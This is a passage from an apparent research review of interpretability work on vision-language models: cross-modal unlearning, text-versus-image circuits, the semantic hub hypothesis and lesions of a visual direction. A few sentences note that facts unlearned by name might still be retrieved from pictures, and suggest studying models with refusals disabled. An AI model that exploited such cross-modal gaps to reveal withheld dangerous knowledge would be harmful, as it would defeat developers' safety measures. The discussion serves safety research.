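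Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, give a reason to take the second possibility seriously. They argue that to answer a question about a picture, a model has to work out what the picture shows and then recall the fact. They compared 14 vision-language models with the language models they were built on, or with the same model answering text-only questions if it had no separate backbone. Even among pictures that the vision-language model had identified correctly, 11 of the 14 answered fewer questions correctly from pictures than were answered from names. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 19%, while its backbone scored 30%.

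Venhoff and colleagues trace this to timing. The backbones start to recall facts in their early layers, as they process the name. In the LLaVA models, the identity of a pictured thing becomes clear only in the middle or later layers, too late for the early layers to contribute to recall. To test this, they took questions that only the backbone had answered correctly and copied its early-layer activity for the name into the LLaVA models. On average this corrected 35% of the errors, compared with 16% when they copied the activity to random positions.

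That result supports the timing account better than it supports a common store, since the copied activity came from another model and may have carried the fact with it. Asking a model to reason in writing before answering copies nothing from another model. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on picture questions from 28% to 43%, while its backbone gained only five points. Once the model has written down the name of what is in the picture, it can use the route from names, and at least some of the facts missing from its direct answers were therefore available. Written reasoning didn't help LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose accuracy went from 19% to 18%.

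Differences in timing could also explain why image unlearning transferred better in UNLINK-VL. If name questions use an early and a late stage of recall, and picture questions use only the late one, text unlearning could damage the early stage and leave picture answers intact. Image unlearning would have to act on the late stage, which both kinds of question need. Venhoff and colleagues found this arrangement in the LLaVA models but not in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which used both stages for pictures as well. Liu and colleagues tested a newer Qwen model, so the explanation may not apply to it.

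The evidence favours one store with two routes for at least some facts. The clearest support comes from the favourite numbers, which a model learned by name and then retrieved from pictures. The case is weaker for facts learned in pretraining, because a model may have been trained on them many times in both modalities and stored more than one copy. A common store with partly separate routes would explain the UNLINK-VL scores, but so would partly overlapping stores or a gate that is somewhat sensitive to modality.

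### Why harmful behaviour shows the opposite asymmetry

When Balaji and colleagues unlearned harmful behaviour, text training carried over to pictures better than picture training carried over to text. For facts, Liu and colleagues found the opposite. The two groups used different losses, and Balaji and colleagues' loss explicitly rewards refusal, but neither asymmetry seems to depend on the choice of loss. Refusal training in UNLINK-VL showed the same asymmetry as the other three methods. Yao and colleagues used a loss modelled on NPO for unsafe behaviour and found text training more effective even on picture questions.

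What the model has to learn may matter more. Refusing harmful requests is a single broad rule, and most models have already had some training in it. Training on text can strengthen this tendency, which then applies to pictures that the model interprets as part of a harmful request. No comparable rule covers the birthplaces, directors and founding dates in UNLINK-VL. Taylor Swift's birthplace is a fact to withhold only because it is hers, so what the model learns can stay tied to the name or the picture that identified her.

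The text examples also differ in how much they share with the picture questions. Yao and colleagues replaced each picture with a description of what it showed, so their text training covered the visible content that made the request unsafe. In UNLINK-VL the text gives only a name, and a photograph of Taylor Swift doesn't contain her name. For a set of harmful memes about COVID, where much of the content was already writing, Yao and colleagues found a similar advantage for training that included text. They also cite an earlier benchmark, MLLMU-Bench, in which the relative strength of text and multimodal unlearning depended on the type of task.

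Balaji and colleagues' tests also made transfer look easy in one direction and hard in the other, because their picture test consisted of images of writing and their text test included questions with harmless answers. UNLINK-VL avoids this problem by testing the same fact in both modalities.

Differences in which weights the researchers trained are a less likely cause. Balaji and colleagues' main experiments changed only the language model, while Liu and colleagues' image unlearning could in principle also change components that handle only pictures. But damage to those components would lower picture scores and leave text scores alone. That would weaken transfer from pictures to text, which was the stronger direction for facts. Differences between the models are harder to rule out, because LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS are about two years older than Qwen3-VL, and neither group tested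 both kinds of unlearning on the same model with matched questions.

Such an experiment could vary only the breadth of the target. Researchers might train one copy of a model to decline all questions about birthplaces, using the names of 200 people, and train another copy to decline them for a random 100 of those people but answer for the rest. They would then test both copies with pictures, and would include people the first copy had not seen in training. If text training carried over to pictures for the general rule but not for the arbitrary list, the breadth of the target would explain much of the conflict. That result would also mean that a model could consistently refuse dangerous requests in both modalities and still reveal, when shown a picture, a particular dangerous fact that developers had unlearned by name.

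## Comparing the circuits for the same task in text and in images

In unlearning experiments, researchers change a model and infer which parts it was using from the abilities it loses. Another approach is to ask an intact model matched questions in text and in pictures and measure which components contribute to each answer. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) did this with five tasks and three vision-language models in *Same Task, Different Circuits*. They found that the models use mostly different components for text and picture questions, but many of these components are interchangeable.

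### Finding the components behind an answer

A circuit is a small set of a model's components that is enough to perform a task. The components Nikankin and colleagues looked at were attention heads, which move information from one position in the input to another, and neurons, which process each position separately. They counted the same neuron at two positions as two components.

Researchers use activation patching to find out which components matter. Suppose a prompt lists "book tree book cup cup ball tree" and asks how many times "tree" appears, so the answer is 2. A second prompt has a different list, for which the answer is 3. The researcher runs the model on the first prompt but gives one neuron the activity it had on the second. If the model's output now favours 3 more than before, that neuron carries information that the count depends on. Researchers measure this with the logit difference,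 which is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its score for the other one.

Patching every component in turn would take too long, so Nikankin and colleagues estimated all the effects at once:

$$E(u)=\left|(a'_u-a_u)\,\bar g_u\right|.$$

Here $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the activity of component $u$ on the first and second prompts, and $\bar g_u$ is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to that activity, averaged over five inputs between the two prompts. They ranked the components by this estimate and kept the top few per cent as a candidate circuit.

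To test a candidate, they gave every component outside it the activity from the second prompt and calculated its faithfulness,

$$F=\frac{LD_{\text{circuit}}-LD_{\text{none}}}{LD_{\text{full}}-LD_{\text{none}}},$$

where $LD_{\text{full}}$ is the logit difference of the intact model and $LD_{\text{none}}$ is the difference after patching everything. If the intact model scores 6, the fully patched one −4 and the circuit 4, faithfulness is 8/10, or 80%. For each task and modality, Nikankin and colleagues took the smallest circuit that exceeded 80%. Up to a fifth of the effect can therefore come from components that the circuit leaves out, and the two modalities might share some of those.

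The models were Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. The tasks were counting objects, two-number arithmetic, naming the colour of an object from its place in a row, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral. In the factual task, the text version named the person and the picture version showed them. The researchers removed pictures that revealed the answer, such as a basketball player holding a ball.

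### Different components with similar functions

Nikankin and colleagues split each circuit into three parts by position. The data part covers the list, name or picture that the question is about. The query part covers the words of the question, and the generation part covers the last position before the answer. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in at least one, adjusted so that 0% is the overlap expected from random circuits of the same size and 100% means the circuits are identical.

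| Part of the circuit | Overlap between text and pictures | Faithfulness after exchanging this part |
|---|---|---|
| Data | About 0 | Falls to the level of random components |
| Query | 12% | Stays high |
| Generation | 38% | Stays high |

The average overlap was 18%. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) traced learned features instead of neurons and likewise reported distinct visual circuits that can handle mathematical reasoning.

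Nikankin and colleagues replaced the query components of the picture circuit with the text circuit's components at the same words, then tested the modified circuit on picture questions. They also did the reverse. They did not transfer any activity between modalities, so the result shows that the components most important for processing a question about a text are also good enough for processing the same question about a picture.

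The data parts were not interchangeable, which is less surprising, since components chosen for reading words may be useless for reading image patches. The parts were not interchangeable even in Gemma-3, whose language model was trained with images from the start.

### How much low overlap means

A difference in size between two circuits limits how much they can overlap. If a text circuit had 20 components and a picture circuit had the same 20 plus 60 others, the overlap would be 25%. In 14 of the 15 combinations of model and task, the picture circuit included a larger share of the model's components than the text circuit did, partly because pictures take up more positions. The adjustment for random circuits doesn't remove this limit.

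The result also depends on the size of the components being compared. Venhoff and colleagues also studied factual recall in Gemma-3-12B, but scored whole attention and neuron layers instead of single heads and neurons. They found that this model, like Qwen2.5-VL-7B, used the same early and late stages of recall for names and pictures. Both findings can be correct if the two modalities use different neurons in the same layers.

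Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this effect on six text tasks. They found a circuit for each example, then looked for components that recurred in at least half of a task's examples. These recurring components made up a median of 89% of each circuit when the components were attention heads and whole neuron layers, but only 4% when they were single neurons. The coarse circuits were hardly specific to their tasks, though, and even unrelated tasks such as addition and school science questions shared many components. Two standard ways of estimating importance also produced different circuits for the same task and model, with an overlap of 0.23 for coarse components and 0.16 for neurons on a scale from 0 to 1.

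A 12% overlap between text and pictures is hard to interpret without knowing how much two text circuits for the same task would overlap. Nikankin and colleagues compared their figures with those for random components, which is a much easier standard to beat. The 38% overlap for the generation part should instead be compared with the overlap between unrelated tasks, because some components may help produce any one-word answer.

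Comparisons between models can give much higher figures. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) compared four pairs of models, each with one vision-language model and one text model, and found that the models in a pair shared 68% to 75% of the neurons they used for inference. Some of these models have the same language backbone, so part of the overlap may be inherited. Two models can also share neurons even if the vision-language model uses different ones for text and images.

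### Redundancy and the place of the store

Two circuits can share few components and still be interchangeable if the model has more components capable of a job than the job requires. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) showed this within a single text task in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. GPT-2 had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name (here, Mary). They found a set of 1,158 connections that did this perfectly with all other connections switched off. A second search, which penalised reuse of the first set, found 1,289 connections that also did it perfectly. The two sets had 96 connections in common, an overlap of 4.1%. Even without the penalty, the sets found by 20 searches from different random starting points had only 20 connections in common.

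A search with a random starting point could return two nearly separate circuits even if modality made no difference. Nikankin and colleagues' method has no random starting point, so the low overlap they found probably reflects a difference in how much each component contributes to answers about text and about images. But a component that contributes less in one modality may still be able to perform the task there.

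The effect of removing the query components of the text circuit depends on whether the model can use the corresponding picture components instead. If it can, text answers will survive, as they would with redundant copies. If it can't, text answers will fail while picture answers survive, and the model will look as though it has separate stores. Nikankin and colleagues tested whether each circuit was sufficient when they patched everything else. Showing a dissociation requires removing one circuit from an otherwise intact model and testing the other modality, which they didn't do.

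The circuits would be evidence about an amodal store only if researchers knew where in them the model looks up facts. Four of the five tasks, all except factual recall, require little or no lookup because the prompt already contains the objects, numbers or scene. Venhoff and colleagues found that text models begin to recall facts while processing the name, which belongs to the data part. That part may therefore contain some of the stored information as well as the route to it, so the failed exchange of data parts is equally consistent with separate stores and with separate routes. If recall happened at the query or generation positions instead, the successful exchanges would support either a single store or redundant copies.

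Dividing the data part by layer could help. Researchers might find that the picture circuit needs its own early components to recognise Dennis Rodman, but the text circuit's later components can then supply his sport. That would suggest that the model stores the fact once and reaches it by different routes from text and from images.

### The semantic hub hypothesis

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, compared the representations that a model forms instead of the components it uses. They proposed that language models bring inputs with similar meanings close together in their middle layers, whatever language or modality the inputs arrive in. The name comes from the hub in the temporal lobes that neuropsychologists proposed to explain semantic dementia. For a picture $x$, its own caption $y$ and an unrelated caption $z$, the hypothesis predicts

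$$\mathrm{sim}(h(x),h(y))>\mathrm{sim}(h(x),h(z)),$$

where $h$ is the activity of a middle layer and sim is the cosine between two such vectors.

Wu and colleagues found this pattern for 1,000 pictures and captions in two vision-language models, LLaVA and Chameleon, though neither had a training objective that explicitly rewarded it. They also found it for recorded sounds and their labels in an audio model, and for 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences in several language models. They then converted middle-layer activity into words using the step that normally produces the model's output. When Llama-3 read Chinese, its activity from about layer 17 to layer 31 was closer to the English word for what came next than to the Chinese word. When LLaVA processed plain patches of colour, the closest word in its vocabulary was the colour's name just over 20% of the time at best.

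Similar representations might have no effect on what a model does, so Wu and colleagues also tested the effect of changing them. In their image test, they gave Chameleon pictures containing two colours, such as red and blue. From a chosen layer onwards, they replaced the activity at the red patches with a vector for the word "green" minus the vector for "red", then asked which colours the image contained. They counted a trial as successful only if the model answered green and blue, because a vector that merely made the model likely to say "green" could have displaced blue too. At the best layers, over 80% of the 48 trials succeeded.

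The test shows that the later layers can use a word's vector in place of a picture's. It is weaker evidence that the picture's own activity resembled the word, since the intervention overwrote that activity. Wu and colleagues consider the objection that they in effect gave the model a half-text, half-image input. They reply that Chameleon can't normally process half an image, and that they held the word's vector constant across layers, which doesn't happen with ordinary text.

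In their experiment with sounds, they added to the model's activity instead of replacing it. While the audio model processed an animal's sound, they added the vector for another animal's name, subtracted the vector for the right name, and asked whether the animal was a mammal. The answers shifted towards the added animal. The model had to use knowledge about an animal, not just repeat its name, but the added word alone may have been enough to retrieve that knowledge. *Through the LENS* (2026) reports steering a vision-language model both within and across modalities, using targets derived from groups of related image patches and text.

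A hub of this kind doesn't have to be an amodal store. The word "dolphin" and a picture of a dolphin could lead to similar activity in the middle layers even if the model had already retrieved some facts about dolphins from the word in earlier layers. But the hypothesis does make a shared store more plausible for anything the model recalls after the two representations converge.

Nikankin and colleagues found that the model's activity for a picture gradually became more similar to its activity for the matching text, but largely after the model had passed the information on to later positions. This is compatible with text and images having separate circuits for data. To test whether the delay mattered, they copied picture activity from later layers back into earlier ones. Accuracy on picture questions rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about a third of the gap with text.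 They chose the best pair of layers for each model and task, so the true benefit may be smaller. The same treatment usually helped text questions less, which suggests that extra computation wasn't the main cause of the improvement.

Factual recall benefited least overall, gaining 0.3, 2.4 and 1.8 points in the three models. In Venhoff and colleagues' LLaVA models, copying activity back in this way corrected only 13% of the errors they studied, slightly fewer than the 16% corrected by inserting a text model's activity at random positions. Late convergence seems to explain part of the difficulty with reading pictures, but there is only weak evidence that correcting it improves access to stored facts.

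### Several circuits for one text task

A difference between text and picture circuits need not be due to modality, because small changes to a text task can also change its circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made 32 variants of four text tasks, changing the wording, the difficulty or the kind of names but not the task itself. They then found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. A circuit failed to transfer if its faithfulness fell short of the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling error could explain. Across three models, they compared 136 pairs of variants:

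| Result | Pairs | Median overlap of the circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transferred | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one transferred | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither transferred | 7 | 0.45 |

In one task, the model read which box held each of eight objects and then had to say what one box contained. For Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first box in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth, although the prompts used the same vocabulary and format. If the relevant item's position in a list can change the circuit this much, replacing the list with a photograph could easily change it too, even if the model has no separate system for pictures.

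The overlaps in the table are also of little use for judging function, because they are almost identical for pairs that transferred in both directions and pairs that transferred in only one. Rai and colleagues measured connections between large components, so these figures aren't comparable with the 12% and 38% between modalities. They still suggest that the exchange of parts deserves more weight than the overlap.

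The text and picture versions of Nikankin and colleagues' factual task differed in more than modality. To keep every word in a fixed position in the text prompts, the researchers used only names that fitted a set length. This left 416 to 454 text prompts, depending on the model, compared with 1,265 picture prompts. About two-thirds of the picture questions therefore had no matching text question. The prompts also mixed athletes, landmarks and musicians, and a model may not use the same circuit for all three.

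Faithfulness can't reveal such a mixture. Rai and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a mixture of half arithmetic and half box questions, and found a single circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. Yet the circuit for arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes alone scored 0.12 on arithmetic. A vision-language model could similarly use one store for landmarks in both text and images but separate stores for athletes, and finding a single faithful circuit for each modality wouldn't reveal this difference.

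A better comparison would use the same people in both modalities and add a second text version with different wording. If swapping parts between the two text versions caused as much damage as swapping them between text and images, modality would not be the explanation. Researchers could also repeat the analysis separately for athletes, landmarks and musicians.

### From one-word answers to harmful ones

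Nikankin and colleagues restricted their tasks to questions with one-word answers and measured only the first token when an answer had several. They also left out harder visual reasoning because current open models did badly at it. Harmful capabilities usually involve much longer answers, which the first token predicts poorly. When a model with safety training receives a dangerous request, its first token may mainly determine whether it begins a refusal or an answer. Patching would then find the components that control whether the model refuses, and could miss the ones that hold the dangerous knowledge.

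Long answers also change the comparison between modalities in a way that a circuit for a one-word answer couldn't show. Once a model has named what a picture shows, it can continue as it would for a text question. The components that differ between text and pictures might then matter only for the first sentence, while components that both kinds of request use produce the rest of the instructions.

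Researchers could start by testing a model with its refusals disabled on short factual questions about dangerous subjects. Swapping parts between the text and image circuits would show which components can perform the task, and removing components of the text circuit would show which of them are necessary for each modality.

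## Removing a visual direction while the model reasons over text

A lesion can also test whether a model uses something it learned from images when it answers a question without images. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* by removing a direction that separates text from images and testing the model on text alone.

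### The direction and its effect

Their main example is Chameleon-7B, which converts pictures into tokens and processes them alongside words. Every token has a starting vector in a table. Zhang and colleagues averaged the vectors of the text tokens, averaged those of the image tokens, and scaled the difference to length 1:

$$v=\frac{\mu_{\text{text}}-\mu_{\text{image}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{text}}-\mu_{\text{image}}\rVert}.$$

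While the model worked on a question, they replaced the activity $h$ leaving a chosen layer with

$$h-\alpha\,(h\cdot v)\,v.$$

The product $h\cdot v$ measures how far the activity $h$ points along $v$. With $\alpha=1$, the lesion removes the part of $h$ along $v$ and leaves the part at right angles to $v$ unchanged. For example, if $h$ is $(3,4)$ and $v$ is $(1,0)$, the result is $(0,4)$. D'Incà and colleagues used the same formula with a plus sign to strengthen refusal. For most other models, including Qwen3-VL, Zhang and colleagues computed a separate direction at each layer from the activity at text and image positions.

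The main comparison uses two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tests. In the navigation task, the model reads a series of steps and turns and says whether they lead back to the starting point. In the logic task, it decides whether an expression built from "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not" is true. Removing the direction at layer 5 lowered accuracy on navigation by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on logic by 5.6 points.

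The navigation score is odd, however. Guessing between the two possible answers should get about half the questions right, but the intact model scored 42.0% and the lesioned one 14.4%. A model that had only lost track of its position should have done better, so many of the lesioned model's replies probably contained no usable answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that on yes-or-no tasks where Chameleon-7B starts near or below chance, some of the change reflects the kind of answers it gives rather than its reasoning.

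They put more weight on tests in which the lesioned model still gives complete answers. In one, the model reads a description of a scene and chooses, from four options, what someone standing elsewhere in it would see. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 59.3% to 27.3% on the easier version and from 68.7% to 26.0% on the harder one, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Because it still gave complete answers to about 99% of the questions, this is better evidence that the lesion damaged its ability to solve the problem.

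### One lesion, two tasks

Zhang and colleagues subtract the change in navigation from the change in logic, $5.6-(-27.6)=33.2$, and call the result a 33.2-point double dissociation. By the classical definition, this is a single dissociation because there is only one lesion. The total also includes a 5.6-point improvement in logic, which isn't evidence of damage.

A second lesion would have to lower accuracy on logic and spare navigation in the same model. Researchers could look for one by, for example, removing a direction that separates logic problems from other prompts. The two lesions together would also have to meet Shallice's criterion, because otherwise navigation might just need more of a resource that both tasks use.

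Other researchers use the term more strictly. In *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025), removing single units from a network caused more errors on invented words than on real ones, and the paper reports "only a single, rather than double, dissociation". *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for dissociation in both directions by removing the neurons most important for each of 46 tasks and measuring performance on the other 45. Removing neurons chosen for one language task lowered performance on other language tasks by 20.4% and on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. The damaged models made grammatical errors but mostly reasoned correctly. Removing neurons for physical reasoning instead led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. Even a result like this doesn't establish separate modules, and *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language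 Models* (2026) cites Plaut and Shallice's networks as the counterexample.

Zhang and colleagues did apply two different lesions to one model, Janus-Pro. It has one visual system for understanding pictures and another for generating them, both connected to the same backbone, and the researchers derived a direction from each. Removing either one lowered navigation by a similar amount, 28.7 points for generation and 24.0 for understanding. On two other tasks the effects crossed:

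| Task | Generation direction removed | Understanding direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles about the order of five objects | −24.0 | +1.3 |
| Choosing the correct order of adjectives | +1.3 | −16.7 |

This has the form of a classical double dissociation, but Janus-Pro was tested on 27 tasks, which make 351 pairs, so there are many chances to find a crossed pair. Scores on the same kind of puzzle with three or seven objects changed by less than four points under either lesion, so it would be unwise to conclude that ordering puzzles depend on the generation direction.

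### Random directions and the choice of strength

To check that navigation isn't just easier to disrupt, Zhang and colleagues removed 101 random directions from Chameleon-7B, and none had as large an effect as the visual direction. But a random direction usually carries less of the model's activity. At layer 5, the visual direction accounted for about 0.13% of the squared length of the activity, five times the share of a random one. So they repeated the test with 20 random directions, scaling each lesion to change the activity by the same amount as the visual one. Applied to layers 0 to 7, these lesions gave an average difference between logic and navigation of −1.9 points, with a standard deviation of 3.6, while the visual lesion gave 15.2. The effect therefore depends on which direction is removed, not only on how much activity is removed.

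The size of the effect is less certain. The lesion that gave the figure of 15.2 gave a difference of 32.0 points in the main comparison, 25.4 in a run covering all 27 tasks, and 20.0 in another experiment, all with the same layers lesioned. The layer-5 lesion first lowered navigation by 27.6 points, but by only 13.2 in a later run with a higher starting score. Zhang and colleagues attribute the variation in the navigation results to differences between protocols and sessions. The effect is in the same direction in every run, but the headline figure of 32.0 is the largest.

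The choice of removal strength, $\alpha$, could also inflate the results. Six of the ten model versions used $\alpha=1$ throughout. For those that needed a weaker setting, the researchers repeated the selection on 125 questions and tested the chosen strength on 125 others. The difference was 20.0 points for the early layers of Emu3 and 9.6 for Janus-Pro, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Liquid was much more sensitive to strength. When the researchers removed the direction from its last seven layers, raising $\alpha$ from 0.50 to 0.55 reduced navigation accuracy from 44.8% to 8.8%.

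The validation covered the strength but not the layer. Zhang and colleagues scanned layers and candidate directions, discarded those that failed the random-direction test or badly damaged the logic task, and kept the combination with the largest difference. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of statistical methods, calls using the same data to choose a question and answer it "double dipping". *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes the same problem in neuroscience, where researchers may define a region by its response and then test that response.

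To illustrate the selection bias, suppose that none of 32 layers matters and that sampling gives each measured difference a standard deviation of four points. The largest of 32 independent differences would still average about eight points. Selection couldn't produce a 33-point effect by itself, but it could make a real effect look larger. Zhang and colleagues also tested their fixed settings on other spatial benchmarks, and accuracy fell there too, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on the questions they used for selection.

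### What models trained without images add

All these questions were text, so the input contained no pictures. Leaving pictures out of the input can't show whether image training affected the answers, because whatever the model learned from images is still in its weights. Testing that requires a model that was never trained on images.

*Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) separates the two comparisons. Suppose a model trained on text and pictures scores 80% when it receives both and 65% when it receives only text. The 15-point gap measures what it loses without the picture. Measuring how image training affected its answers to text requires a second model, trained only on text. If the second model also scores 65%, image training neither helped nor harmed those answers. If it scores 75%, the first model may have come to rely on pictures at the expense of text.

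Zhang and colleagues took directions from several multimodal models and removed them from text models. Unless noted otherwise, the last column shows how much better the models did on the logic or other control task than on the spatial task after the removal.

| Direction taken from | Model lesioned | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | Chameleon-7B | 32.0 |
| Chameleon-7B | LLaMA-7B | Navigation fell by 2.0 |
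| Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen2.5-7B | 18.5 |
| BAGEL | Qwen2.5-7B | About 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-8B | About 34 |

They conclude that multimodal training introduced the mechanism in Chameleon and strengthened an existing one in the Qwen models. The first conclusion is weak because Chameleon was not built on LLaMA-7B. Its developers trained it from scratch on a mixture of images, text and code (*An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling*, 2024). There is no reason to expect two networks that started separately to use the same direction for the same purpose, so Chameleon's direction may be practically random in LLaMA. LLaMA could have a similar mechanism along some other direction. The two Qwen2.5-7B rows show that this can happen, because the same text model responded selectively to the direction from Qwen2.5-VL but not to the one from BAGEL.

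The positive result in Qwen2.5-7B is more informative. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), the developers started the vision-language model's backbone from Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5-7B learned from text alone, yet removing the direction damaged its spatial answers more than its logical ones, so image training can't have created whatever the removal damaged. In Qwen3, the effect was slightly larger in the text model, so the results don't show that image training enlarged it. They do suggest that image training made the effect more specific, because removing the direction lowered scores by about five points on every task in Qwen3-8B but left the control tasks intact in Qwen3-VL-8B. Qwen3's training data are not fully public, so even this comparison is uncertain.

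A text model could have such a mechanism because text describes the visible world at length. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained sixteen models, each on 30 billion tokens of a different kind of writing, and then connected them to a vision encoder. The models that did best on tests of counting, spatial relations and similar visual skills had learned from code, mathematics, academic writing, or writing about subjects such as art and food. A direction that separates pictures from words may partly coincide with one that a text model already uses to follow a description of a scene.

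Unlike a lesioned model, a model trained without images has also had the chance to learn another way of doing the task. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) proposes drawing conclusions about human cognition from components that a model never had, and contrasts this with classical double dissociation. Studying a model that never had a component can show that the component isn't needed to acquire an ability, but not that a model that has the component would keep the ability after losing it. Similarly, the skills of someone born blind don't predict how a sighted adult would cope with sudden blindness.

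### Image training can change how a model handles text

The two Qwen2.5 models differ in more than images, because their developers trained the backbone on another 2.6 trillion tokens of mixed material. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) used a small network so they could control the training more closely. The network read a list of coloured shapes, then a second list that assigned an item to each shape, and had to name the item that matched a colour. If the circle was red and was assigned item A, the answer for "red" was item A.

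Buzeta and colleagues first trained the network on the task in text, with at most eight shapes. On longer lists it was right only 37.2% of the time. They then trained it on pictures of the shapes, and then on a mixture of pictures and text, again with at most eight shapes. Its accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5%.

Copying activity between pairs of prompts showed why image training improved accuracy on text. The network trained on text had learned to match positions, for example by linking red to the third shape. That method fails on pictures, where shapes can appear anywhere, so the network learned to match colours and shapes by what they were, and it kept doing so when it returned to text. Longer inputs could also have explained the improvement, since a picture occupies many more positions than a short list. But adding meaningless tokens to the text training raised accuracy only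 to 57.5%, while combining them with image training raised it to 83.6%.

This experiment shows an effect of image training that no lesion to the picture input could reveal, because the test contains no pictures. However, the new method isn't visual, and a direction that becomes important through image training might likewise help the model link pieces of information in some general way. Zhang and colleagues leave this open and say that their lesion doesn't show whether a model forms anything like a mental image.

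Comparisons of ordinary models give mixed results. On the text-only spatial questions in *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B scored 42.1% and Qwen3-8B scored 37.9%. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) also found that vision-language models outperformed their backbones. *Grid Spatial Understanding* (2026) found no clear relation between image training and reasoning about grids described in text. In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B did no better than Qwen3-32B on spatial puzzles presented as text. Any benefit seems to depend on the task, and scores can't show whether two models solved a task in the same way.

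### Where the pattern breaks down

If the lesion damages spatial reasoning in particular, it should do more harm to tasks that are more spatial. Zhang and colleagues had four language models rate tasks from 0 to 5 for how much they lead the reader to picture a scene, and two people checked the ratings. After adjustment for baseline accuracy, the lesion did more harm to more spatial tasks in six of seven models. The exception was Qwen3-VL-8B, whose navigation score hardly changed even though navigation had the highest rating, while its scores on some tasks with low ratings fell. The large effect reported for this model comes from a different pair of tasks, one about the arrangement of coloured objects and the other a puzzle about who is telling the truth.

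In Qwen3-VL-32B, the lesion raised navigation accuracy by 39.3 points in one run and lowered it from 70.7% to 57.3% in another. It also reduced the model's accuracy at recalling the colours and materials of objects from 100% to 29%, in descriptions with no spatial relations. Zhang and colleagues infer that the direction has a broader role in the larger model, so they call it "vision-shaped" rather than spatial. The wider label fits the result but makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since damage to either spatial or non-spatial tasks can now count as support for it.

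In BAGEL, which, like Janus-Pro, has separate visual systems for understanding and generation, the main lesion was far from selective. It lowered accuracy by 53.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, and by 25.2 points on a test of logical reasoning. Zhang and colleagues treat these drops as signs that the dose was too strong for those tests, but the same dose produced BAGEL's 16.8-point difference in the main results. Testing only navigation and a few easier controls would have missed the damage to arithmetic.

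The result for Chameleon-30B was nearly a false negative. Seven methods based on the difference between text and images produced no selective effect, and the researchers at first concluded that spatial reasoning had become independent of that difference in the larger model. Removing a direction that separated navigation prompts from logic prompts also impaired almost nothing. It seemed to work better because it produced a 6.3-point difference between spatial and control tasks that had not been used to choose it, but almost all of that difference came from improvement in the controls. The two controls improved by 2.4 and 9.6 points, while the three spatial tasks changed by 0.0, −1.2 and +0.4.

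The earlier methods had never passed images through Chameleon's own image tokenizer as part of a full prompt. When Zhang and colleagues did this and recalculated the direction, removing it from layers 12 to 23 lowered the navigation score from 57.6% to 24.0% but barely changed the logic score, which went from 55.6% to 55.2%. They withdrew the earlier conclusion. A search for the visual part of any capability could fail in the same way, so finding no effect after removing a direction is poor evidence that the model doesn't use what it learned from images.

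### Possible copies and a partial rescue

In Emu3, removing the visual direction from the first eight layers caused a selective loss of 20.8 points, and removing it from the last eight caused a selective loss of 17.2 points. The two removals affected the same tasks to similar degrees, with a correlation of 0.97. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model holds redundant copies of the same spatial information.

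However, the early lesion alone reduced navigation from 41.6% to zero, which shouldn't have happened if the early and late layers held redundant copies. Two stages that the model needs in sequence would explain this better. The early lesion must also have lowered logic by 20.8 points to produce the reported difference, so general damage may be part of the explanation. Only a combined lesion could test for redundancy properly, and the researchers didn't report one.

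The late effect also depended on how Zhang and colleagues made the direction. They first used random image tokens. When they used real photographs instead, the early lesion still worked, but the late one produced no difference between the tasks. They accept that, on this evidence, Emu3 has only one important window, in the early layers.

An experiment on BAGEL tests more directly whether one pathway can stand in for another. The questions are text, so neither visual system is processing a picture. The "pathways" are directions in the shared backbone, which the researchers found by giving each system images. They removed the generation direction, then increased the activity in 16 directions derived from the understanding system by a tenth. If those directions held a usable copy of the lost information, amplifying them might restore the answers to spatial questions.

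| Condition | Navigation | Geometric shapes | Control tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 58.0% | 36.0% | 77.6% |
| Generation direction removed | 3.6% | 18.8% | 44.0% |
| Understanding directions then amplified | 4.8% | 33.6% | 49.1% |

Accuracy recovered by an average of 6.9 points on the spatial tasks and 5.1 points on the controls, so the recovery was not specific to spatial reasoning. Most of the gain came from recognising geometric shapes, and navigation barely recovered. The understanding directions may contain some of the same information as the removed visual direction, or amplifying them may partly compensate for general disruption.

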